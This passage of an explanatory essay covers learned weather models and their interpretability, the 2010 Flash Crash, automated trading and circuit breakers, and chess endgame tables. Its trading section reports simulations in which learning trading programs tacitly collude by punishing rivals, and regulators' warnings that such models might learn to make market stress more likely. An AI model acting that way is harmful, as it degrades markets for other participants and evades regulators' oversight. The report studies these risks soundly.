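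A network trained to keep its average squared error low may forecast weather that could never happen. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, forecasting half a storm over both gives a smaller average squared error than guessing one of them.

GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, avoids this by producing many possible forecasts. It starts from random noise and, guided by the two most recent weather states, removes the noise in stages until it has a plausible picture of the weather 12 hours later. Different starting noise leads to a different forecast, so if the storm hits the first town in 30 of 50 runs, a forecaster can put the chance at 60%. Price and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2025) that GenCast beat the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. One 15-day run takes about eight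 minutes on a single chip.

Selz and Craig recorded the computing time used by ICON and by Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. The table lists the time for each experiment in core-hours. One core-hour is one processor core working for an hour.

| Model | Time step | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 1 to 24 hours | 16 |
| ICON, 20 km boxes | 36 seconds | 2,900 |
| ICON, 2.5 km boxes | 4.5 seconds | 1,300,000 |

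After three days, the typical error in high-altitude wind was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment, with Pangu-Weather marginally ahead.

Weather services have adopted learned models while keeping their physics models. The European Centre put its own network, AIFS, into regular service alongside its physics model in February 2025 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 with a network adapted from GraphCast. The network needed about 0.3% of the computing power of its physics counterpart. The agency reported better forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks at longer range, but worse forecasts of cyclone strength. It also launched a system that pools forecasts from both kinds of model. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026)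 write in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that by August 2026 the best learned models were ahead of physics models on a wide range of common measures, but that the sources of this accuracy remain poorly understood.

### Testing what the networks learned

A network could score well by matching patterns in past weather or by learning something closer to the physics. One way to find out which is to give it situations unlike any in its training data. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Pangu-Weather the average weather of a season, corrected its output so that this average stayed constant, and then added a disturbance in one place. The effects spread outwards at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training ruled that out.

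In one test, the researchers lowered the pressure about five kilometres above the North Pacific in Pangu-Weather's input and left the winds unchanged. Real air would flow towards the low pressure, and the Earth's rotation would gradually turn it until it circled the low. The model's wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise as it strengthened, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure.

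In another test, weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic faded, while those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that would have grown rapidly died out, as theory predicts. They also added a weak source of heat in the tropics and an upper-level disturbance over the Pacific, and both produced familiar patterns of waves and storms. These comparisons were mostly qualitative, because they did not run the same experiments on a physics model.

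Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very fast in thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales, which limits useful forecasts to about two weeks however good the observations are. Selz and Craig ran several forecasts whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the equation-based model ICON, the forecasts diverged rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather, a measure of the differences grew only about threefold in three days and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

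Their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six models, including GraphCast, GenCast and a hybrid that calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor.

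This failure hardly affects daily forecasts, because Pangu-Weather and ICON behaved much alike when the initial differences were as large as today's real uncertainty. But a scientist who used Pangu-Weather to study how far ahead the weather can possibly be forecast would wrongly conclude that there was no limit.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the missing butterfly effect and the high accuracy have the same cause. Training data leave out small, fast processes, so the networks learn their usual effect on large weather systems without reproducing their fast-growing errors. The team tested this on a much simpler chaotic system with 8 slow quantities and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow quantities, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on the full data, they showed something close to a butterfly effect, and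 their forecasts were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave them for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew more realistically. The team also trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. One gave useful results for 6.5 days, even though physical equations break down when run in reverse, because friction then magnifies errors instead of damping them.

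The explanation by Hassanzadeh's team is short enough to hold in mind, and it predicts what will happen when someone changes the training data. It is therefore a partial account of the method, though it doesn't explain how a particular network produces a particular forecast. The team reached this explanation without decoding any network's internal activity.

Storms stronger than any in the training data are a more practical worry. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained several copies of the neural network FourCastNet on weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one copy on all the data, another with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, and others with those cyclones removed from only one ocean region. They then tested the copies on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

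All the copies were about equally good at forecasting the world's weather overall, but the copy trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. This weakness could not be seen in its overall score. Copies that lacked strong storms in only one region still showed some skill at forecasting them there. The networks could therefore apply what they had learned in one ocean to another, but they could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

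*Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found a similar weakness in AI forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. Physics models have an advantage because their equations of motion apply to a record storm just as they do to a breeze, although their tuned formulas may not.

### Inside GraphCast

Researchers have also begun to examine the internal activity of learned weather models. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break down GraphCast's activity halfway through its 16 rounds into 4,096 features. One feature was active where there were tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 for agreement with maps of real storms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea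 ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that this is only a correlation.

They then changed the strength of the cyclone feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida of 2021. The storm weakened when they turned the feature down and strengthened when they turned it up. It kept roughly its normal path and died out over land, except at the highest setting, where it grew out of control. At moderate settings, the wind and pressure around its eye also stayed in balance, as they do in a real hurricane.

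A cyclone is nonetheless spread over many features. Liu and colleagues compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. By their measure, a storm's position was related to the equivalent of about 18 features, its pressure pattern to about 60 and its intensity to about 700. When they retrained the autoencoder from different random starts, the individual features changed, as they often do, but the same general pattern reappeared.

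Some of the internal features that matter to GraphCast's forecasts have no evident physical meaning. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, studied a feature that stays active at the same internal points whatever the weather. Removing it raised the error of a two-day forecast of the large-scale pressure pattern by 19%. An auditor who checked only the features with meteorological names would miss it.

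Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's known tendency to make fast-growing cyclones too weak. They strengthened a feature associated with rising storm air in forecasts of seven cyclones. When they chose the best setting for each storm after the event, the typical error in central pressure fell by 51%. When they chose it from the other six storms, as a forecaster would have to, the error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unaltered forecast. Using a feature associated with rotating air reduced the error to 2.5 hPa, and a simple statistical correction that required no knowledge of GraphCast's internal workings reduced it to 2.3 hPa.

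Beylich and colleagues come closer to describing how a whole forecast takes shape. They converted the internal numbers from each round of processing into weather maps, using the network's own final stage and a simple fitted adjustment. They did this for GraphCast and two other learned models with quite different designs, Aurora and ArchesWeather.

In all three, a rough forecast existed before the main rounds of processing. For most quantities, GraphCast's first and last stages alone cut the error to between 30% and 70% of the error from predicting no change in the weather. The early rounds then made broad corrections, and later rounds added finer detail, such as sharper winds along a front. The corrections also shrank. For one measure of the pressure pattern, they fell from as much as 300 units in the first rounds to about 40 near the end. Different designs may lead to a similar general procedure.

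That outlines the method but doesn't give the rules for making each correction. Nanda's team could write down the formula their addition network used and then delete nearly everything else in the network, but nobody can do this for GraphCast. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such techniques extensively to weather models.

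### Whether a network's forecast explains the weather

Someone who cannot explain GraphCast might still hope to learn from it why a storm occurs. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks whether a scientist gains this kind of understanding just by training a network and using it successfully. Beisbart argues that such understanding requires an explanation that is at least roughly correct and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The scientist must also have good reasons to accept the explanation and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened in drier air.

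Beisbart rewrites a network's forecast as the conclusion of an argument. The first premise is that today's temperature, pressure and so on have certain values, and the second is that the weather depends on those values in the way the network calculates. A physics model's forecast has the same form, but scientists can break its second premise down into known laws of fluid motion, which explain many things besides weather. Nobody can yet say whether a network's second premise contains a law or only a mass of correlations, because we again lack a higher-level description of the network.

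One reply is that a network could hardly forecast so well unless it had picked up the real causes. Beisbart accepts this argument in principle, but thinks today's networks work on too narrow a range of problems for it to succeed. Tests of weather models support both sides. Pangu-Weather responds realistically to artificial disturbances, which is hard to explain if it merely copies past maps. But the butterfly effect is missing from neural forecasts, which shows that forecasts can be accurate without capturing all the physics.

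The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that a model's opacity need not prevent scientists from understanding the world with it. She holds that evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents matters more. Beisbart replies that scientists may have excellent evidence that a network tracks the right correlations and still not know why those correlations hold.

Other philosophers point out that scientists can learn about causes by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a statistical climate model, which reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences. Beisbart agrees that this can reveal a cause, if the model is accurate and no hidden factor changes along with the input, but he thinks it falls well short of a full explanation. For example, Hakim and Masanam's dry hurricane experiment indicates that hurricanes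 need moisture, but not why they need it. Meteorologists already knew the reason, which is that condensing water vapour releases heat. Pangu-Weather doesn't separately calculate that heat, and someone who had only its forecasts would not learn about it.

Beisbart's conclusion is convincing for a forecaster who simply runs a network. Work on GraphCast's interior could change that, since he allows that a network may contain an explanation nobody has found. So far researchers have mostly recognised things that meteorologists had already named. Beisbart makes a similar point about a network that recovered the law of gravity from the orbits of the planets. He calls the result "explanation in, explanation out" because the designers had built two of Newton's other laws into the network.

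### Checking forecasts against the weather

Forecasters can test a model against the weather as a substitute for understanding how it works. Thousands of instruments show within days whether each forecast was right, and a weather service can run a new model beside the old one for months before relying on it. Few other users of opaque machines can test them this way. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

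This check works the same way for both kinds of model. Anyone with a barometer reading could see that Richardson's forecast was wrong without knowing his equations. But understanding the method still matters after a failure. Lynch could find out what had gone wrong and correct it, whereas engineers whose network fails to predict a storm can often do little more than retrain it or adjust its output.

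The check is also weakest for the events people most need to know about. Ordinary days dominate the average scores, and a record-breaking storm has no close precedent to judge the model by. Comparing the network's forecast with a physics forecast helps in such cases, but the two are not fully independent because the networks learned from data that a physics model helped to produce.

The data used to judge a forecast also matter. For the seven cyclones that Gu and Last studied, the lowest pressures in ERA5 were more than 40 hPa higher than in the best measurements, because ERA5 is too coarse to capture the centre of a storm. A network could match ERA5 perfectly and still badly underestimate a hurricane's strength, so forecasters also need to test it against direct measurements.

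Nobody can check a climate projection for 2080 within days, and a learned model that does well over a week may drift to impossible values when it runs for much longer. *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (Chandler, 2026) describes a partial safeguard developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers build a physical constraint into a network so that its predictions provably stay within certain bounds. The guarantee holds even if nobody can explain how the network works, but a projection within those bounds can still be wrong.

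## Automated markets and the crash of 6 May 2010

Engineers investigating a neural network's bad weather forecast know which program to examine, but a financial market has no single program behind it. Thousands of traders send orders, many by computer, and these orders together determine prices. Such markets are faster than any person because computers can trade within thousandths of a second. Economists have also argued since the 1940s that markets bring together more knowledge than any person could. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Researchers still disagree about why it happened.

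### How orders meet

The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the contract trades. Each index point is worth $50 per contract, and prices move in steps of a quarter of a point, or $12.50. The contract trades only on one electronic exchange, which keeps an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell.

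Suppose the book looks like this:

| Price | Contracts buyers want | Contracts sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100.75 | | 60 |
| 1,100.50 | | 30 |
| 1,100.25 | 50 | |
| 1,100.00 | 40 | |
| 1,099.75 | 70 | |

Nothing trades yet, because the highest bid is a quarter of a point below the lowest asking price. Then a pension fund sends an order to sell 100 contracts at whatever price it can get. The exchange's matching program fills the highest bids first and, among bids at the same price, the earliest. The fund therefore sells 50 contracts at 1,100.25, 40 at 1,100.00 and the last 10 at 1,099.75, for an average of 1,100.10. The highest remaining bid is half a point lower than before, although nobody has learned anything new about the companies in the index.

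Some of the waiting orders belong to market makers, traders who offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference. A market maker who buys a contract at 1,100.25 and sells it at 1,100.50 makes $12.50. But if she is holding 50 contracts when the price falls by two points, she loses $5,000. She therefore keeps her holdings small and sells soon after she buys. Some exchanges require market makers to keep quoting prices. The E-mini market did not, so they could stop at any moment.

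A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to send, change or cancel orders. The pension fund could use one that sells ten contracts a minute for ten minutes, giving new buyers time to arrive. A market maker could use one that raises and lowers her two prices as her holdings change. Each program is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can say what it is for.

### Hayek on what prices know

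*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic argument for relying on a market that nobody understands as a whole. The economist Friedrich Hayek was replying to defenders of central planning, in particular Oskar Lange. A planner with complete information about resources and people's wants could in theory calculate the best use of everything, but Hayek objected that nobody ever has this information. It exists in scattered pieces, such as a shipper's knowledge of which boats are sailing half empty, and much of it would be out of date before it reached a central office.

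Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If someone finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the new use start to use less tin or switch to another metal. They would do the same if a large mine closed. Dourado explains, in a commentary also called *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the price conveys only that tin has become scarcer, and manufacturers don't need to know why. The market can therefore outperform any planner at this task, even though no participant could explain the whole.

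Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who defend planning, have replied that modern computers could do much of the calculation that Hayek thought impossible. Their reply concerns whether a planner could match the market, and does not address Hayek's claim that people already depend on a process none of them can see as a whole.

The argument is weaker for automated trading, because a price carries knowledge only if the people behind the orders know something about what they are trading. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin double can't tell whether a mine has closed or an algorithm has malfunctioned, because the price doesn't include the reason.

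### The crash, minute by minute

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events of 6 May from trading records. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the regulators' final report at length. In a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton recalled that markets had been nervous all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. He added in *Crash Cart* (2010) that sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. Nautilus identifies the company as Waddell & Reed, which had been making similar trades for decades.

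The company used an algorithm that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took. On the three days before, traders had exchanged about 99 contracts a second. At that rate, 9% was about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have lasted well over two hours. On 6 May trading was so much heavier that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. The last time the company had sold this many contracts in a day, it combined manual orders with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

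High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They don't want to hold contracts for long, so they soon began reselling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly before 2:45:28, according to the regulators, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The reselling raised the trading volume, and because the selling algorithm responded to volume, it sold faster, as Kyle (2014) describes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*.

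By 2:45:28, buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange matched none of them. It then set a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

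Individual shares kept falling. Some traders had been buying cheap E-mini contracts while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall from one market to the other. Many firms then switched off their systems or withdrew their offers, and sell orders were filled at whatever prices remained in the order book. These included "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post to meet a formal duty and never expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and Apple shares briefly traded at nearly $100,000.

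Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but someone who had sold a $100 share for $45 did not get it back, because the price had fallen by only 55%. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back at its earlier level.

Working out what had happened took far longer. The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. For the 151-page preliminary report, the SEC had collected records of 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities at every exchange for every millisecond. Euromoney's *FX comment* called that report "not very illuminating" because it offered six working hypotheses and no clear choice between them.

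### Rival explanations

The final report put most weight on the large sale and the shortage of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues support this with records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. The 16 accounts they identified as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts together, and slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold around 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than either the high-frequency traders or the market makers were willing to hold.

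Kirilenko's team also tested whether the fast traders changed their behaviour that afternoon. They measured, second by second, how the traders' holdings moved with the price on normal days, and compared this with the period when prices were falling. The fast traders' behaviour barely changed, whereas the slower market makers' did. If that is right, the fast programs followed their usual pattern rather than malfunctioning, but the pattern had different consequences in that afternoon's market.

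The fast traders' usual pattern of trading did little to cushion price movements. On normal days, they accounted for about 34% of the buying that took up sellers' waiting offers, but 58% just before a price rise and 15% just after. They bought the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could update their offers. In an earlier version of the study, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The two findings are compatible, since a program can make a fall worse while trading as it usually does.

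Other researchers questioned how aggressively the mutual fund company had sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund company's algorithm never sent orders for immediate sale and only posted offers for buyers to accept. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund company's trading data and found that about half of its orders were for immediate sale.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, think that links between markets also had to break down before the crash could happen. The E-mini and a fund called SPY both follow the S&P 500, so their prices should match. If one becomes cheaper, traders normally buy it and sell the other until the gap closes, which also lets a seller in one market draw on buyers in both. They found signs that this link broke down just before the crash. At one point, people could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than others were offering to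 pay for SPY, and nobody closed the gap. The shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash.

They estimate that the breakdown cost the mutual fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which makes the company look more like a victim than a culprit. But they call their evidence "suggestive", and the order of events doesn't establish the cause, because traders may have stopped closing price gaps after they had already noticed something wrong and no longer trusted the prices. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen wrote that the true cause of the crash was still not understood.

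In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked alone in London. US authorities accused him of helping to cause it by spoofing, or placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Large fake sell orders make other traders expect a fall, so they lower their own prices, and the spoofer can profit from the movement. *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (Peterson, 2015) puts his alleged profits from spoofing at $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

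His plea established that he had cheated, but not that he had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the data in fine detail and judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it. They blamed market conditions combined with a large sell order executed in an especially disruptive way. They also found a fault in the public price feed. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports that the feed began sending increasingly old prices for SPY at about the time the crash began. This delay might help explain why traders stopped trusting the link between the two markets.

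The study by Kirilenko's team can't show whether Sarao's spoofing contributed to the crash. It used a complete record of trades, but spoofed orders are meant to be cancelled before they trade, so the record doesn't include them.

Most researchers agree that no news about the companies explains the fall, and that a very large sale came when the market was already short of buyers. They disagree about whether the sale would have been enough to cause the crash without the broken link between markets, the delayed prices or the fake orders, and about how much the fast traders added to the fall. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of these removed, as Nanda's team could rerun its adding network without one of its frequencies. *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) instead reconstructs the main elements of the day in nine computer simulations.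 These can show that an explanation would work, but not that it is the true one, because the simulated traders are only what the designers imagine.

### The Treasury market in 2014

A similar event in another market had no obvious large seller. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes. A slightly disappointing report on retail sales had already moved the market early that morning, but the sudden rise and fall began an hour later, at 9:33, without any apparent news, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15* by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues. Over the whole day, the yield on ten-year bonds (the annual return to a buyer, which falls when the price rises) moved across a range of 0.37 percentage points, a very large swing for one of the world's most heavily traded markets. It ended the day only 0.06 points below where it had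 started.

Five official bodies spent nine months on their joint report, U.S. Treasury (2015), with access to trading data that outsiders could not see. They wrote that their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement" (quoted in JD Supra). They did identify conditions that probably contributed. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets*, these included changes in investors' positions and in their view of global risks, a thinner order book, and changes in who was buying and selling.

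The crash can still have an explanation despite this finding, because several conditions can combine to cause an event. A crowded room can overheat because of forty people, a closed window and a warm evening, and it would be a mistake to keep looking for one person responsible. But investigators can seldom use this kind of explanation to predict the next crash, because conditions such as thin order books also occur on many days without one.

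### Readable parts and unexpected behaviour

The crash of 2010 presents almost the reverse of the puzzle about neural networks, whose parameters nobody wrote. People wrote most of the programs that traded on 6 May, and their firms could read them. The mutual fund company's rule fits in one sentence. Firms keep their programs secret from each other, but a regulator can demand to see them. Even so, people failed to foresee how the programs would behave together.

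A rough model of the selling rule shows how this can happen. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm begins by selling 900. Fast traders then pass each of these contracts around until it has changed hands ten times, which adds 9,000 to the volume. Volume is now 19,000 contracts, so the algorithm sells 1,710. The next minute it sells 2,439, and its sales keep rising towards 9,000 a minute.

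If every contract changes hands *m* times, each minute's sales are 900 plus 0.09 × *m* times the previous minute's sales. With *m* at 5, sales level off at about 1,640 a minute. When *m* is above 11.1, the multiplier 0.09 × *m* is greater than 1, and sales keep growing until the seller has nothing left or the buyers are gone. Neither the fund nor any fast trader could have found this threshold in its own code, because *m* depends on what all the others do.

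The real market was more complicated than the model, but the model is still an account of a method in the full sense, because it is short and predicts when trouble will start. The market is easier to understand than a large neural network in that people can often explain a dangerous combination of programs once they have noticed it. Noticing one in time is difficult because thousands of programs can combine in an enormous number of ways, firms change their programs all the time, and a combination may do its damage in less time than a person needs to read a warning.

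Slowing everything down would solve only part of this problem. Someone who replayed 6 May on paper, order by order, with every firm's code at hand, would know why each order went out. But to learn whether the crash would have happened without the large sale, they would have to work through the whole afternoon again with that sale removed, and guess what the human traders would have done.

### Traders that learn

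Some trading programs now learn their own rules, which combines the difficulty of understanding neural networks with that of understanding markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to see what such programs might learn from trading with one another. In their market, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others trade at random. An informed trader who buys heavily pushes the price up towards the true value, which erodes the trader's own advantage. Informed traders as a group make the most money if they all buy slowly, but each could earn more by buying more than the others.

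The simulated traders used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each action is in each situation. After every trade, it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the result, and over time it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. Yang (2025), in slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether the strategies these programs settle on match those that economic theory predicts. The traders could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to hold back in their trading and made higher profits than competing traders would be expected to make.

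Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In the first, the programs learned to punish one another. If one bought too much, the price moved more than usual, and the others responded by trading heavily for a while, which wiped out everyone's profits. Each program therefore learned not to buy too much. This requires prices clear enough for the programs to detect when one of them has done so.

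The second way is closer to a shared mistake and involves no punishment. Suppose a program estimates that a large order earns 50 and a small one 40, and moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Three large orders happen to earn nothing because of random trading by others. The estimate for large orders falls to 45, then 40.5, then 36.5, and the program switches to small ones. It may hardly ever try a large order again, so its estimate stays too low. Bad luck affects large orders more than small ones, and programs that learn in the same way tend to abandon large orders together.

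A regulator could not tell from the profits alone which of the two had occurred, but could test for it by making one program trade heavily and watching the others. Programs that had learned to punish would retaliate, while programs that had made the shared mistake would carry on as before. As with the Clock and the Pizza, different processes can produce the same results, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to change the results. For example, a rule that hides individual trades might prevent punishment but would not correct the mistake.

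In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about blame, and it would matter in court, where a price-fixing case usually depends on proof of an agreement, but it doesn't change the economic result. When informed traders hold back, prices contain less of what they know, and the market becomes worse at the job Hayek praised it for.

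The simulations are far from showing that real trading firms have this problem. The programs were simple, all learned in the same way, and repeatedly traded against the same few rivals. A real market also contains people and many kinds of program, and new competitors can enter when profits are high. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators want to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable, so calm trading alone would not reassure them.

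Official assessments have treated learned misbehaviour mainly as a risk to prepare for. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable for them and then act to make it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, reported that efforts to monitor the use of AI in finance were at an early stage and suffered from gaps in the data. Regulators who don't know which firms use learning programs, or for what, will struggle to test how those programs behave together.

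### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker, such as the five-second pause in 2010, is a rule that stops or limits trading when prices move too far too quickly. In 2010, the exchange's system checked whether a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the E-mini more than six points below a reference price, a move worth $300 a contract. This check required no information about who was selling or why, so people can use a circuit breaker as an emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong.

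Regulators soon extended the idea to single shares. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on trading pauses, "even as we work to understand the causes of the volatility". The first version began that June, more than three months before the final report on the causes. It stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

The evidence from 6 May for such pauses is good but comes from a single case. The E-mini stopped falling when trading resumed, even though the mutual fund company's algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell and kept selling them. This suggests that the main problem was a lack of buyers at that moment, and that a few seconds gave them time to return. Perhaps they would have returned anyway at such low prices. The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares reached their lowest prices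 after it ended.

The new rules have since had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, the rules for single securities paused trading 1,278 times in 471 US shares and funds. Many of the funds hold baskets of shares, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading, so they held back from closing the gaps between prices. Menkveld and Yueshen blame a breakdown of this same activity for the crash of 2010. Although each pause followed a sensible rule, the combined effect was to make some prices less reliable.

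In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, falls of 7% in the S&P 500 stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes on four days. On three of those days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The falls had a real cause, and a pause could give investors time to think but could not remove that cause. A circuit breaker cannot distinguish a market that has malfunctioned from one that is reacting correctly to a disaster.

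Traders can also change their behaviour because they know the rule exists. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when it fell to the second limit within minutes of trading resuming. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell while they still could. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading.

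## Chess and Go programs stronger than any person

A chess program is simpler to study than a market, because a single machine chooses the moves and the rules never change. Superhuman play has three main sources. An endgame table lists the solution to every position with only a few pieces left. Conventional programs search through millions of continuations and score them with rules that people wrote. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, judges positions with a neural network that learned from games it played against itself. A modern program may combine all three, but each poses a different problem for people who want to understand the play.

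### Endgame tables

An endgame table lists every possible arrangement of a few pieces and records, for each one, whether the player to move wins, loses or draws with best play, and how many moves a win takes. The table for king and queen against king is small. A programmer can always move the lone king to one of ten squares by turning or reflecting the board. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 37,200 arrangements, each with one entry for White to move and another for Black.

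ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes how a computer fills in the table backwards from checkmate. The computer first marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks each position from which White can reach one of these in one move. Next, it marks each position in which every legal move by Black leads to a position that White wins in one move. The computer repeats these steps until it finds no new positions to mark. In this endgame White can't lose, so the unmarked positions are draws.

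Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is White's turn. (Letters give the column and numbers the row.) If White's king moves to c6, Black's king can only go to b8, where the queen checkmates it from b7, or to d8, where the queen checkmates it from d7. The computer has already marked the positions after both Black moves as wins in one move, so it can mark the position before White's king move as a win in two.

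The same procedure works for endgames with more pieces, although the tables grow quickly. The seven-piece tables, completed in 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions. Eight-piece tables would cover about 38,000 trillion, and programmers are still working on them in 2026.

Anyone can understand why these tables are right, because every entry follows from other entries in one step and a second program can check that they agree. The moves can be much harder to understand. In 1991 Lewis Stiller analysed the endgame of rook and knight against two knights, which players had generally considered a draw. He found a position in which White can force a win but needs 243 moves to reach a simpler winning endgame and 262 to force checkmate. With seven pieces on the board, the longest known forced mate takes 549 moves.

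For hundreds of moves in these sequences, the pieces move around the board with no visible progress. A grandmaster who plays through them can hardly explain them better than a beginner could, yet the table proves that no other move wins faster. People can therefore understand completely how the moves were computed but struggle to understand the moves themselves, which is the reverse of the difficulty with learned weather models.

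### Whether the longest wins have an explanation

The writer Gwern and the AI researcher David Manheim have disagreed about what these sequences imply. Manheim suggested in an online discussion that superhuman chess is still chess, because people can follow most of AlphaZero's moves even if they would not have found them. He wondered whether people could understand the actions of a much more intelligent machine in the same way.

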